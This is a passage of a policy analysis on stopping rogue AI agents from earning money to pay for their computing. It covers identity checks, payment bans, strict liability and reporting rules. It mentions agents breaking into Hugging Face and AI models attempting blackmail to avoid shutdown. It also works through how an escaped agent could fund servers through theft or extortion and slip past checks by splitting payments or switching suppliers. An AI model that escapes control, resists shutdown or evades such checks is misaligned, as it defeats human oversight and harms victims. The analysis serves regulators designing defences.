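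Singapore has published the most detailed procedure. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued a paper with banks and technology firms on SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). Under this framework, software would check every action an agent proposed before carrying it out, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*.

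If a bank's agent proposes to pay a supplier S$2 million, the software first looks for the agent in a registry. It does nothing else until it finds a match, so an unregistered agent would fail this check. It then retrieves the bank's rules, one of which might require a person to approve any payment above S$1 million. Following those rules, it denies the payment, refers it to a person, carries it out or only observes it, and records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

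However, the paper is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will require. The checks also work only inside firms that install them, and an agent with its own wallet doesn't need such a firm.

Britain's proposal is less specific. *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (Rees and Dhawan, 2026) recommends a "trust framework" for agent payments that would include rules on who is liable when agents transact, Know Your Agent protocols, and common technical standards for machines to authenticate each other. Harriet Rees works for Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan for Lloyds Banking Group, and both advise the government as its independent AI Champions for financial services. Their plan is therefore not Treasury policy, although the government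 welcomed it and accepted recommendations from it in *AI adoption plan financial services*.

Rees and Dhawan want industry to develop the standards first, with legislation where appropriate. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Treasury published a consultation on payment services law on 14 July, the same day as the plan. The plan treats that consultation as the opportunity to build the framework.

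The three documents are about letting identified agents pay safely. None proposes penalizing a shop that sells to an unidentified agent or a customer who pays one. Know Your Agent would also do little about a rogue agent with a known owner, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

### Who counts as a stablecoin issuer's customer

In June 2026, FinCEN (2026) and four American banking regulators proposed identity checks on stablecoins that would stop well short of covering every holder. The draft rule implements the GENIUS Act, the American law on payment stablecoins, and would require issuers to identify their customers much as banks do. Before opening an account, an issuer would have to collect the customer's name, date of birth or company formation, physical address and identification number. A post office box or virtual office would not count as a physical address. The issuer would also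 have to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time.

An AI agent has no date of birth or taxpayer number, so a person or company would have to open an account for it. If an individual opens an account for a group that isn't a legal person, such as a civic club, the draft treats the individual as the customer. Regulators would presumably also treat someone who opens an account for an agent as the customer.

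But few holders of stablecoins need an account with the issuer. The draft defines a customer as someone who opens an account, and an account as a formal relationship with the issuer. Owning the tokens doesn't make someone a customer, and neither does a transfer that involves the issuer only through its smart contract.

For example, an exchange that buys a million tokens directly from the issuer is the issuer's customer. A designer who buys 50 of them from the exchange is the exchange's customer. If she sends five tokens to an agent that cleaned up a spreadsheet, and the agent spends them on data, neither the agent nor the data company becomes a customer of the issuer. The issuer would have to identify someone only if the agent, or a person acting for it, asked the issuer to redeem the tokens for dollars.

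FinCEN and the other regulators give two reasons for this limit. A transfer through a smart contract doesn't give the issuer the information it needs to verify anyone's identity. And if every transfer created a customer, issuers would have to identify users worldwide, which the regulators think would be "nearly impossible" and could cripple the industry. They invited comments on this judgement until 21 August 2026.

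The reasoning seems sound for ordinary users. For agents, it means the issuer would identify the exchanges it deals with but hardly any of the wallets that hold its tokens. FinCEN and the other regulators acknowledge that criminals increasingly use stablecoins, so they accepted this gap knowingly. Many exchanges must already run their own checks, but those apply only when somebody uses an exchange.

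### What a rogue agent would have to earn

A rogue agent that pays for its computing can last only as long as its income and savings cover the rent.

Suppose the agent needs a server with eight high-end AI chips, each renting for $3 an hour. This is an assumed round price, since rents vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract. The server would cost $576 a day, or $17,280 for a 30-day month. At $2 an hour per chip it would cost $384 a day, and at $4 it would cost $768.

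With $10,000 in savings and no income, the agent could run for about 17 days. If it earned $200 a day, it could run for about 27 days. To run indefinitely, it would have to earn at least $576 a day, and a second copy would have to earn another $576 a day.

Agents currently spend little by comparison. Hodge estimates that agents on x402 together move between $5,000 and $11,000 a month, which wouldn't rent one such server. His looser test implies about $120,000 a month, enough to rent seven. A rogue agent could also sell to people and ordinary software, which account for most of the roughly $1.6 million a month that remains after his exclusions, but it would compete with every other seller for that money.

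An agent using a smaller model would need less. So would one that paid a company for access to a commercial model instead of renting its own server, as the Gentlemen operator did. But the second agent would depend on an account the company could close.

The ransomware calculation applies here too. If the agent earns $800 a day and spends $576 on computing, it would run at a loss only if a rule stopped more than 28 per cent of its income. If it stole most of its computing and spent only $80 a day, the rule would have to stop more than 90 per cent.

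Savings would also delay the effect. An agent that had earned $800 a day for a month would have $6,720 left after paying its rent. If a new rule then halved its income, it would lose $176 a day and could run for another 38 days. A computing company that refused its money could stop it sooner, when its prepaid time ran out. So a rule on companies that sell computing would act faster than a rule on the agent's customers, provided the agent couldn't find another supplier.

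### Which income a payment rule could reach

The agent could get its money in four main ways, and a payment rule would affect them very differently:

| Source of income | Who provides the money | What a payment rule could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid work | A willing customer | Forbid the customer, or the website that connects them, to pay without knowing the principal |
| Trading | Other traders | Require exchanges to identify account holders, but do little about trades through smart contracts |
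| Theft | A victim who never agreed to pay | Nothing at the time, though it could stop firms from accepting the money later |
| Extortion | A victim under pressure | Forbid or delay the payment, as with a ransom |

Paid work is the income a payment rule could most easily cover, because the customer can choose whether to pay and usually has a legal identity. But it might not earn the agent enough to pay for its server. At 14 cents a sale, roughly the average in Visa's data, that would take about 4,200 sales a day, which is more than 1 per cent of all the genuine transactions on x402 in that period. Larger jobs for companies would bring in more from fewer customers, but those customers would have more reason to ask whom they were paying, since they would want an invoice and someone to complain to. The same rule could cover gifts from people who sympathised with the agent.

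To earn $576 a day by trading at a return of 10 per cent a year, the agent would need about $2.1 million. It could start with less and take much larger risks, but it would then probably lose the money. An exchange that checks its customers should turn away an agent with no identifiable principal. A trade through a smart contract may involve no firm that opens accounts, in which case the American proposal on stablecoins would not affect the agent.

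Theft is already illegal, and an agent that steals money doesn't need the victim to make a payment. Identity checks could still make the stolen money harder to use if the agent had to exchange it or spend it with a firm that asked whose it was.

Extortion could cover the server's rent for much longer than the other sources of income could. The median ransom that Chainalysis traced in 2025, $59,556, would pay for more than three months. A ban on paying would work about as well against the agent as it does against ransomware gangs, though a single payment made despite the ban could keep the agent running for months.

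A rule on paying unidentified agents would therefore do more to stop them from earning money honestly than from stealing or extorting it. To limit an agent willing to commit those crimes, the rule would have to work mainly through the firms that sell the agent computing or exchange its money.

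## How a prohibition on payments with unidentified agents could be written

A company that pays after receiving a ransom note knows it is paying a criminal, but a person who pays online to have a spreadsheet cleaned up may not know that software did the work, let alone whose software it was. Lawmakers who copied the ransomware rules would therefore have to decide how much a person must know before paying becomes an offence.

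Even banks can struggle to tell an agent from an account holder, because some customers have given agents their usernames and passwords, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Banks also struggle to work out whether a customer authorised an agent's actions or the agent has gone rogue, according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says*, which relays reporting by Axios. A website selling data to a stranger would probably find this harder, because it has almost no information about the buyer, while a bank has years of records on each customer.

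Each ransomware rule has a rough counterpart for agents:

| Ransomware rule | Counterpart for agents | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on paying | Ban on knowingly paying a rogue agent | Payers seldom know |
| Sanctions | Strict liability for paying a rogue agent | No list to check before paying |
| Approval step | Official permission before paying an unidentified agent | Far too many small payments |
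| Payment report | Report of dealings with an unidentified agent | The payer may not notice anything to report |

The approval step is the easiest to reject because there would be too many payments to review individually. Visa's figures for x402 imply about 300,000 transactions a day, while Britain's Home Office planned a unit that would take up to 72 hours to respond to a single ransomware victim. Reviewing only payments above a high threshold would remove most of the work, but an agent could then split its charges to stay below it.

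Banking rules suggest a further draft, in which payment firms must refuse any agent without a verified principal.

### A ban on knowingly paying a rogue agent

A ban that covered only knowing payments would not affect ordinary trade. It would apply to a sympathiser who sends money to an escaped agent, and to a computing company that keeps renting to an escaped agent after the police have told it so.

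A ban that applied only to payments with known rogue agents would cover few cases, because a rogue agent has no reason to identify itself. For about a week after the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had connected it with OpenAI's agents, and a company that sold them computing during that week would have committed no offence.

A ban that covers only knowing violations also rewards people who don't ask. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that nobody can blame a business that never checked for what it didn't know, so many will "choose comfortable ignorance" unless the law makes them inquire. Criminal courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth as if they knew it, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the seller suspected something, which is difficult when the sale is for a few cents.

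The government could help by publishing the wallet addresses of known rogue agents, and the law could presume that payment firms had read the list. An agent can generate a new address instantly, but moving its funds there leaves a trail on the public ledger that tracing companies could follow. However, the government could list an agent only after someone had discovered it.

### Strict liability

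Under strict liability, not knowing who was being paid would be no defence. This would remove the incentive not to ask, but it would also punish people who had no way of finding out. A bank can check a ransom payment against OFAC's list, however incomplete, but there is no list to check against until the authorities discover a rogue agent.

Suppose a data company makes a million sales, 100 of them to rogue agents, and the law fines it $1,000 for each sale to a rogue agent. If the authorities discover all 100, the company owes $100,000, which averages 10 cents across its million sales. The average x402 payment is about 14 cents, so the company would probably stop selling to software altogether.

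Strict liability for receiving money has another problem, because anyone can send tokens to a wallet without its owner's agreement. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* was an American appeals case about sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency harder to trace. Willett (2024) wrote for the court that some people could become liable when someone sent them tokens through the service, "even without their knowledge or consent". A rogue agent could put a shop in breach of the law by overpaying it. To avoid this, the rule would need to cover only money that the recipient kept or used after learning where it came from, so liability would again depend on knowledge.

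### What a detector would get wrong

Sellers facing strict liability would want software that recognises rogue agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 payments in a million involve rogue agents, and that a check catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all other payments:

| | Payments | Flagged | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue agents | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
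| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Fewer than one flagged payment in 100 would involve a rogue agent, because rogue agents are so rare that the 1 per cent of lawful payments wrongly flagged would far outnumber the payments that involve them. For half the flagged payments to involve rogue agents, the check could wrongly flag only about one lawful payment in 11,000.

Ransom payments rarely cause this problem, because few bank clients have a computer outage and then wire a large sum to a crypto exchange.

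The cost of the false alarms depends on what people are buying. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged payment, the review would take about 840 hours. At 14 cents each, the million payments would be worth only $140,000, so a seller would do better to refuse every flagged payment and lose about $1,400 in lawful sales. If the payments were for $300 flights, the same policy would lose about $3 million in lawful sales.

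The check would also stop a determined agent less than 90 per cent of the time, because the agent could try several computing companies and may need to get past only one. If it tried ten, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising it, it would have a 65 per cent chance of getting past at least one.

Real checks could easily be worse. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that agents lack the signals that fraud systems rely on, such as a recognisable device or a person's habits in using it. An agent running on a cloud server can look just like a malicious bot.

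### A duty to refuse agents without a verified principal

Under an identity rule, a payment firm only has to check whether a registered person or company is responsible for an agent, not judge whether the agent is rogue. Software can usually do this check in a fraction of a second.

The prohibition would also block lawful agents that lack identification. Suppose that 200,000 of the million payments come from such agents, perhaps because a hobbyist runs one at home or a small firm hasn't registered yet. The firm handling the payments would refuse all 200,000, about 20 times the number of false alarms from the detector. The agents' owners could fix this by registering once, whereas a customer whom the detector flags by mistake can do little about it. But some people have lawful reasons to stay anonymous. One plaintiff in the Tornado Cash case, for example, had used the service to donate anonymously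 to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers.

An identity rule could also stop fewer rogue agents than the detector. If 40 of the 100 rogue payments came from agents with valid or stolen credentials, like the logins that agents used at Hugging Face, the rule would stop only the other 60.

Requiring identification only from agents leaves another gap that is harder to close, because an unidentified agent can pretend to be a person. Payment firms could require identification from everyone who pays from a private wallet, but American regulators have judged it nearly impossible for stablecoin issuers to identify every user.

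The duty would be most useful if it applied to firms that sell computing or open accounts. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, argues that money-laundering and sanctions law might already require banks to link each agent to a verified customer. Covering computing companies would probably require a new law. It could apply only to computing purchases above, say, $100 a day, which would exempt most small ones but not the $576-a-day eight-chip server in the earlier example. An agent could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its rental among six suppliers, but running one large model on machines in different companies' buildings is slow and awkward.

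The law would need to bind nearly all of these suppliers at once, because an agent that one computing company refuses can apply to the next within seconds. A ransomware gang that can't profit from one hospital moves on more slowly, since it has to buy or find a way into another network. A rule covering only the largest computing companies would mainly send agents to the smaller ones.

### Proposals in 2026

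No government or legislator appears to have proposed a ban on payments with unidentified agents in 2026. The closest is an academic proposal by Arbel and his colleagues for a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Agents taking economically significant actions would have to act through a registered A-corp and present a digital credential. Businesses would have to verify the credential, much as banks verify their customers.

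Arbel and colleagues suggest holding a business jointly liable with any agent it fails to verify, shutting unregistered agents out of the legitimate financial system, and punishing anyone who presents false credentials. The public registry could also record what each agent may do, for example that it may commit its company to no more than $10,000. As with a credit card, the shop would see that the credential was valid but would not normally learn who owned the A-corp. This would partly answer the objection about anonymity. They also describe a lighter version for risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

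Their scheme places no new duty on people acting for themselves, so an agent could avoid it by posing as a human. They expect an escaped copy of a model to have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they can hold to a contract. That seems optimistic when the customer pays in advance, since the seller then has little to lose.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that organisations should admit only registered agents, for the same reason that employers wouldn't accept unidentified human workers.

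Members of Congress have introduced several bills on agents, but none appears to restrict payments to them. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, which would have to show websites that they have valid authorisation, according to Warner's office (2026). The draft would also require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, Paubox reports. A payment law could use such a registry, but the bill's main purpose is to make large online platforms give access to the agents their users choose. The commission could not stop platforms from dealing with providers it had removed from the registry. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

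Other bills deal with the agents themselves or with those who build and run them. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut a system down, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). The AI Agent Accountability Act, which two senators announced on 1 October, would expose companies to civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents they built or ran, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the standards agency NIST write guidelines for finding and verifying agents on an organisation's network, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

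Lawmakers have come closer to the subject in hearings. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that in September a House committee questioned Circle, which issues USDC, about identity controls for payments that software starts. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that in November a Treasury nominee declined to say who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer from a customer's account.

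### Forbidding dealings with something nobody owns

The Tornado Cash case tested whether American sanctions can cover software without an owner. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools deposits from many people and lets each withdraw the same amount to a new address, which breaks the public link between deposit and withdrawal. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the programs that hold the pools. OFAC sanctioned the service in 2022 because North Korea's Lazarus Group had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued, and in November 2024 they won on appeal.

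The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and nobody can own programs that nobody can control or keep others from using. It also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts or services, since a contract needs two parties and the programs were only a tool for providing a service. Willett acknowledged the risk of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions, but wrote that only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

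A rogue agent differs from those programs because it runs on a machine that somebody owns and can switch off. According to the law firm BCLP, the ruling's reasoning would not seem to apply where someone keeps some control. The tokens in an agent's wallet are also easier to treat as property than the mixer's code. But the sanctions law would still be hard to apply, because OFAC would have to name a person or entity and find a foreign interest, and there might be neither if the agent had escaped from an American company.

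Congress could still write a different law. The court was interpreting one statute from 1977 and did not rule that dealings with ownerless things cannot be regulated. A prohibition could apply to the people who pay the agent or sell to it, just as a park can fine a visitor for feeding a bear that nobody owns. Such a law would have little effect where an agent trades through a program like Tornado Cash's, with no person or firm on the other side.

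Some state bills would settle part of the ownership question. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would declare that AI systems are not sentient and cannot be legal persons. It would also bar them from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The bar on property would presumably cover money in an account. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026 (Ohio House, *House Bill 469*). Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", News From The States reports. A Missouri House bill would also keep liability with the people in control of an AI system and void attempts to shift blame solely onto the system.

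These bills would do little to cut off an agent's money. They don't forbid anyone to pay it, and an agent that holds the secret key to a wallet can spend the tokens whether or not the law considers it their owner. The bills assign responsibility to a human but don't help to find that person, which is the difficulty with an unidentified agent. Ohio's bar on AI systems leading businesses would also seem to rule out the A-corp, one of the few detailed schemes for tying agents to their owners.

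### Reports of payments involving agents

Australia puts the duty to report a ransom payment on the victim, because the victim always knows about the payment. A similar duty on everyone who pays a rogue agent would produce almost no reports, since a designer who pays an agent five tokens for a spreadsheet would have no reason to think it was rogue. The duty would have to fall on firms and be triggered by something they can observe.

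American rules on suspicious transactions offer a start, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on agents that trade, points out that customer checks assume a human account holder. Launderers could exploit that gap by passing money through a chain of agents to hide who finally receives it. American banks generally have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. An agent charging 14 cents per sale would need more than 35,000 sales to earn that much, and no single sale would stand out, but a month's rent for its server, at $17,280, would exceed the threshold.

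So the better reporter is the company that sells the computing. The law could require it to file a report whenever a customer without a verified principal buys more than $1,000 of computing in a month. This probably wouldn't overwhelm the authorities for now. By Hodge's estimates, genuine trade on x402 totals about $1.6 million a month, so at most 1,600 customers there could spend more than $1,000 on anything, though others would pay by different routes. An agent could split its rent among 18 wallets to keep each below $1,000, so the threshold should apply to the server's monthly cost, regardless of who pays.

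Each report to the authorities would include the wallet address, the amounts, the dates and which machine the customer was using. If the seller had asked the customer for more information, the report could also include the items that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists for a Know Your Agent check, such as who operates the agent and which model it runs. Reports from several sellers might show that one wallet was being used to rent servers in three countries.

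Reports about agents would have an advantage over ransom reports mainly because they could arrive in time to act on. A ransom report arrives after the gang has the money, but an agent needs its server every day, so the police could ask the computing company to switch the server off while the agent was still running. The company would also have less to fear from reporting than a ransom payer has, since it usually wouldn't be admitting to anything. Limits on how the government can use reports, like Australia's, would matter mainly if the law also forbade the sale being reported.

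An agent that steals computing power by running on someone else's computers without permission would leave no payment record, and only the owner of those computers could report the theft.

### When an agent demands the money

Extortion by an agent is the case closest to ordinary ransomware. The victim has received a threat, so it knows it is paying an extortionist, which removes most of the uncertainty that undermines the other drafts. Bans, payment reports and duties on negotiators and exchanges could all apply as they do now.

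A law could forbid paying in response to a threat to lock, damage or publish data, whoever or whatever makes the threat. This wording would avoid disputes over whether software can be a "threat actor", and victims would not have to work out whether they are dealing with a person. If the rules were looser for agents, gangs would claim to be agents.

An agent might also want something other than money. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. A ban on payments would not cover a company that gave in to such a threat by leaving the model running, because the company would pay nobody. Australia's reporting rule is somewhat broader because it counts services and other benefits as payment. It would probably cover a company that gave an extorting agent free computing after a cyber attack, but it is unclear whether leaving the agent switched on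 is a "benefit".

Sanctions would add little if nobody was behind the agent. If a sanctioned gang was behind it, sanctions would apply even to an American victim that believed the agent was acting alone.

Extortion by agents could be harder to make unprofitable because it may cost so little. In the earlier example, a ban would have to stop more than 99 per cent of payments, up from 83 per cent, if an agent spent only $439 on network access and $4 on model fees.

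However, refusing to pay may harm the victims of such an agent less, because an agent that nobody has heard of has no reputation to protect by returning the files. JADEPUFFER's agent didn't keep the decryption key, so a ban on paying it would not have harmed the victim.

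## Who would resist such a prohibition, and how strongly

A company whose files an AI agent has locked would object to a payment ban for the same reasons as any other ransomware victim. But a wider prohibition would mostly affect people who are not being threatened, and some firms would gain from it. The table below assumes the identity rule, under which payment firms and companies that sell computing must refuse any agent without a verified principal. No government appears to have consulted on such a rule, so the last column is a judgement, based where possible on how each group responded to related questions in 2026.

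| Group | What it would lose | Likely resistance, compared with a ransom ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People and firms that use agents | Purchases that fail until they register, and some privacy | More widespread but much milder |
| Shops and data sellers | Sales to unregistered agents | Weak if payment firms do the checking, strong if sellers must |
| Computing companies | Some customers, and the cost of identifying the rest | Stronger |
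| Freelancers hired by agents | Fees, possibly for finished work | Stronger in principle, but nobody has organised it |
| Agent developers and card networks | Little for large firms, more for small ones | Weaker from large firms |
| Crypto firms | Payments between private wallets | Much stronger |
| Banks | Little | Weaker, and some might support the rule |
| Insurers | Little | Weaker |
| Victims extorted by an agent | The chance to recover by paying | About the same |

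### Banks have already shut agents out

Four large American financial firms changed their policies on customers' agents in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents move money in customers' accounts, though agents can still read some account data through approved services. Wells Fargo instead changed its terms so that, from 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk and the bank treats anything an agent does as authorised by the customer. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, a Reuters report of 22 October by Nair, Basil and colleagues, added that Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents, although a person familiar with the bank said it had not seen any rogue agents.

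The banks have a reasonable security case. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said "you don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. There is much less evidence of harm. Schwab blocks only 10 to 20 attempts to move money each week, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

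Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household savings from current accounts paying about 0.1 per cent to alternatives paying between 3.3 and 5 per cent. National Law Review cites an estimate that the cost to banks could be $47 billion a year.

The banks' blocks go further than an identity rule would, because they stop agents even though the bank knows whose account the agent is using. A prohibition on unidentified agents would therefore cost banks little, and it would make some of their competitors do checks that banks already do. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, so a government proposing the rule could expect some support from both banks and regulators.

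Banks would probably dispute who pays when the check fails. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Bank of America is working out who should be liable for payments an agent authorises, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK. Financial firms raised the same question about liability under the British ransom ban.

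### Sellers want to choose

Some large sellers are also turning agents away. Amazon has put technical blocks on Muse, Meta's personal assistant, and has sent legal demands to the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. The airline Delta and the review site Yelp have shut agents out too. These companies could presumably find out who was behind many of the agents, so they may have other reasons to refuse them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that an agent that serves only its user may ignore advertising and impulse offers.

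A seller that wants to be free to refuse agents may still object to having to check them. For a data company that charges 14 cents a sale, even a cheap check could use up the profit. If the payment firm did the checking, the data company would lose only its sales to unregistered agents. Lawmakers could therefore avoid much of the resistance from sellers by leaving them out of the rule.

The rule would lose its most useful part if it left out companies that rent computing power. None of these companies appears to have taken a public position, but they would have good reason to object. The eight-chip server in the earlier example brings in $17,280 a month, and a customer who pays in advance poses little risk of nonpayment, whoever it is. They could also argue that customers would move to foreign suppliers. This argument is stronger than the similar one about ransomware because an agent can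 change suppliers in seconds.

### People who use agents and people who work for them

Most people who use agents would notice the prohibition only once, when they registered. A customer whose agent failed to order a book would be annoyed but could order it herself. She would have far less reason to campaign against the rule than a manufacturer has to oppose a ransom payment ban that could stop it from recovering its files.

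A smaller group, including hobbyists who run their own agents and people with good reasons for staying anonymous, would object more strongly. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill on agents, for example, would create a federal registry and count even a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider. She would have to register before her agent could use the access the bill guarantees.

Freelancers could have the most sympathetic complaint. Suppose an agent hires a translator through a website and pays her $80 in stablecoins when she delivers the text. If the law forbids her to accept money from an unidentified agent, she may learn that her client is one only after she has done the work. She would lose the $80, and a rogue agent could even benefit from the rule by getting the translation for free.

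A better rule would require the website to verify the agent's principal before the translator starts, or to collect the fee in advance from a verified payer. Ransom bans don't help with this problem because they never take money from someone who has earned it. No organisation appears to have spoken for freelancers on the question in 2026, so their objection, though a good one, might have little influence on a draft law.

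### Developers and Warner's bill

Large developers and payment networks are already building ways to identify agents. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to notify companies when an agent is acting for a customer, and Visa and Mastercard are building registers of agents. An identity rule would turn a service these firms already want to sell into a legal requirement. Small developers have more to lose, because they would have to join someone else's system or pay to prove their identity.

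Warner's proposals suggest what developers might want in return. On 2 June 2026 he wrote to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, warning that unclear rules for agents in finance were holding back innovation and putting customers at risk. He asked Bessent to bring together banks, technology firms and consumers to clarify those rules. He also asked whether protections on new payment systems, including stablecoins, would be at least as strong as existing ones. He did not ask the Treasury in the letter to restrict payments to unidentified agents.

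Senator Mark Warner's draft bill followed on 29 June. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent to act for them. Large platforms are those with more than 50 million American customers, and they include personal finance services. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists online banking as one use. A bank of that size could no longer shut out every outside agent. If it refused a registered agent on security or privacy grounds, it would have to report why to the Federal Trade Commission and give the agent's provider about 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal.

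The same draft lets a platform refuse any agent whose provider has not registered. An identity rule would also depend on registration, but it would require platforms to refuse unregistered agents. Developers would also gain from registering, because start-ups could compete on equal terms with the largest technology companies, according to Senator Mark Warner's office. A ransom ban gives victims nothing in return unless the government pays for their recovery.

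But a registry can show who is responsible for an agent without showing what the agent will do. Under the draft, a provider could register by declaring that it meets the terms, and the commission would have up to 180 days to evaluate the declaration. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that keeping an agent faithful to its user, and verifying that it has stayed faithful, is a very hard technical problem.

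Banks would probably resist being forced to open their accounts to agents, and their record suggests that they could delay it for years. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with services that customers had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date passed in April 2026 without effect. Warner's bill, which he introduced in July, is still before a Senate committee, and bills that have not become law generally have to start again when the new Congress begins in January 2027, as The Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026) explains.

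### Crypto firms

Crypto firms would resist most strongly, because a prohibition that worked would have to cover payments between private wallets. The Blockchain Association, an American trade group, told regulators in August 2026 that it supported their proposal to make stablecoin issuers identify only the customers they deal with directly. The group contrasted this with attempts to require identity checks for later transactions in the tokens.

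The association was defending a limit that regulators had already chosen, so the letter is weak evidence of how strongly it would resist a broader duty. Its next letter, in October, shows how it would respond to one, although that letter concerned different rules, on who may issue and sell stablecoins. According to The Block's *Blockchain Association says Treasury's GENIUS Act rollout needs clearer DeFi, foreign issuer* (2026), the association wanted parties to be liable for taking part in unlawful issuance only if they had actual knowledge and gave the issuer substantial help. It also pointed out that parties on open networks may see "only a wallet address" for each other.

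This is a strong practical argument against asking ordinary users to check, and a company selling computing to a rogue agent would make it too.

Crypto firms would be defending much more than agents' own spending, which is only about $120,000 a month on x402 even by Hodge's looser test. Software can't reliably tell an agent's wallet from a person's, so a rule that covered agents' wallets would probably have to cover people's too. Crypto firms would therefore treat it as a threat to all private transfers. Some also expect agents to bring them new business. Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues USDC, told a House committee in September that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock, according to PYMNTS.

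Banks have argued the other way about stablecoins. The American Bankers Association told the Treasury that its money-laundering and sanctions rules must also cover what happens to stablecoins after they are issued, including sales through intermediaries, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges regulators to uphold AML/CFT, sanctions requirements for all stablecoin issuers* (2026). In the same letter, the association asked the Treasury to confirm that the rule would place no duties on banks that hold issuers' reserves or provide them with other services. Both industries accept some identity checks, but each would prefer the other to do more.

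The crypto industry does not always get the laws it wants. In September the Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital asset markets that the industry wanted. But the industry would only have to block a ban on payments to AI agents, and blocking a new rule in Congress is usually easier than passing one.

### Insurers and victims of extortion

Insurers do not appear to have taken a position on payments to unidentified agents. They have less reason to resist a ban on these payments than a ban on ransoms, because a customer who refuses to buy data from an unknown agent rarely suffers an insured loss. Some might even welcome the ban. An insurer could cover losses from agents' transactions only if the customer had verified the agent first, much as French insurers can pay for a cyber attack only if the victim files a complaint within 72 hours.

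Almost nothing that makes the prohibition easier to accept applies to a victim extorted by an agent. A hospital would be in the same danger whether a gang or an agent had locked its systems, and it would ask for the same exemptions.

Lawmakers would therefore do better to leave extortion to ransom law. If the prohibition covered it too, opponents of the identity rule could use the hospital as their example, even though most of the rule would have nothing to do with hospitals.

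### No hostages, but a real trade

The strongest objection to ransom bans is that a minister might have to let a hospital turn patients away because the law stops it from paying. Except in cases of extortion, this objection doesn't apply when a firm refuses to deal with an unidentified agent. The person who loses is usually a customer who can find another seller, or an owner who can register the agent and try again.

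A ransom ban can harm victims, but it doesn't stop any trade that a government wants to encourage. A ban on paying AI agents could, because agents also do lawful business. Morgan Stanley has forecast that AI shopping assistants could handle up to $385 billion of American online sales by 2030, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). If a badly written rule stopped 1 per cent of those sales, it would block $3.85 billion of lawful trade in a year, more than four times what Chainalysis estimates ransomware gangs received in 2025.

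That comparison exaggerates the cost of a narrow rule, because most of this shopping would probably go through cards and accounts whose owners are already known. Trade that depends on unidentified wallets is tiny so far. An identity rule that covered only computing companies and firms that open accounts would affect almost none of the forecast sales. Strict liability for every seller would put all of those sales at risk, since a shop can't be sure which of its customers are rogue agents.

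Resistance would depend on how the prohibition is drafted. The narrow rule would probably meet less resistance overall than a ransom ban, though crypto firms would still oppose anything that reached private wallets. Strict liability for all sellers would meet more than a ransom ban, because shops, developers, payment networks and crypto firms would all oppose it. A ban on knowingly paying a rogue agent would meet hardly any, since almost nobody would have to change what they do.

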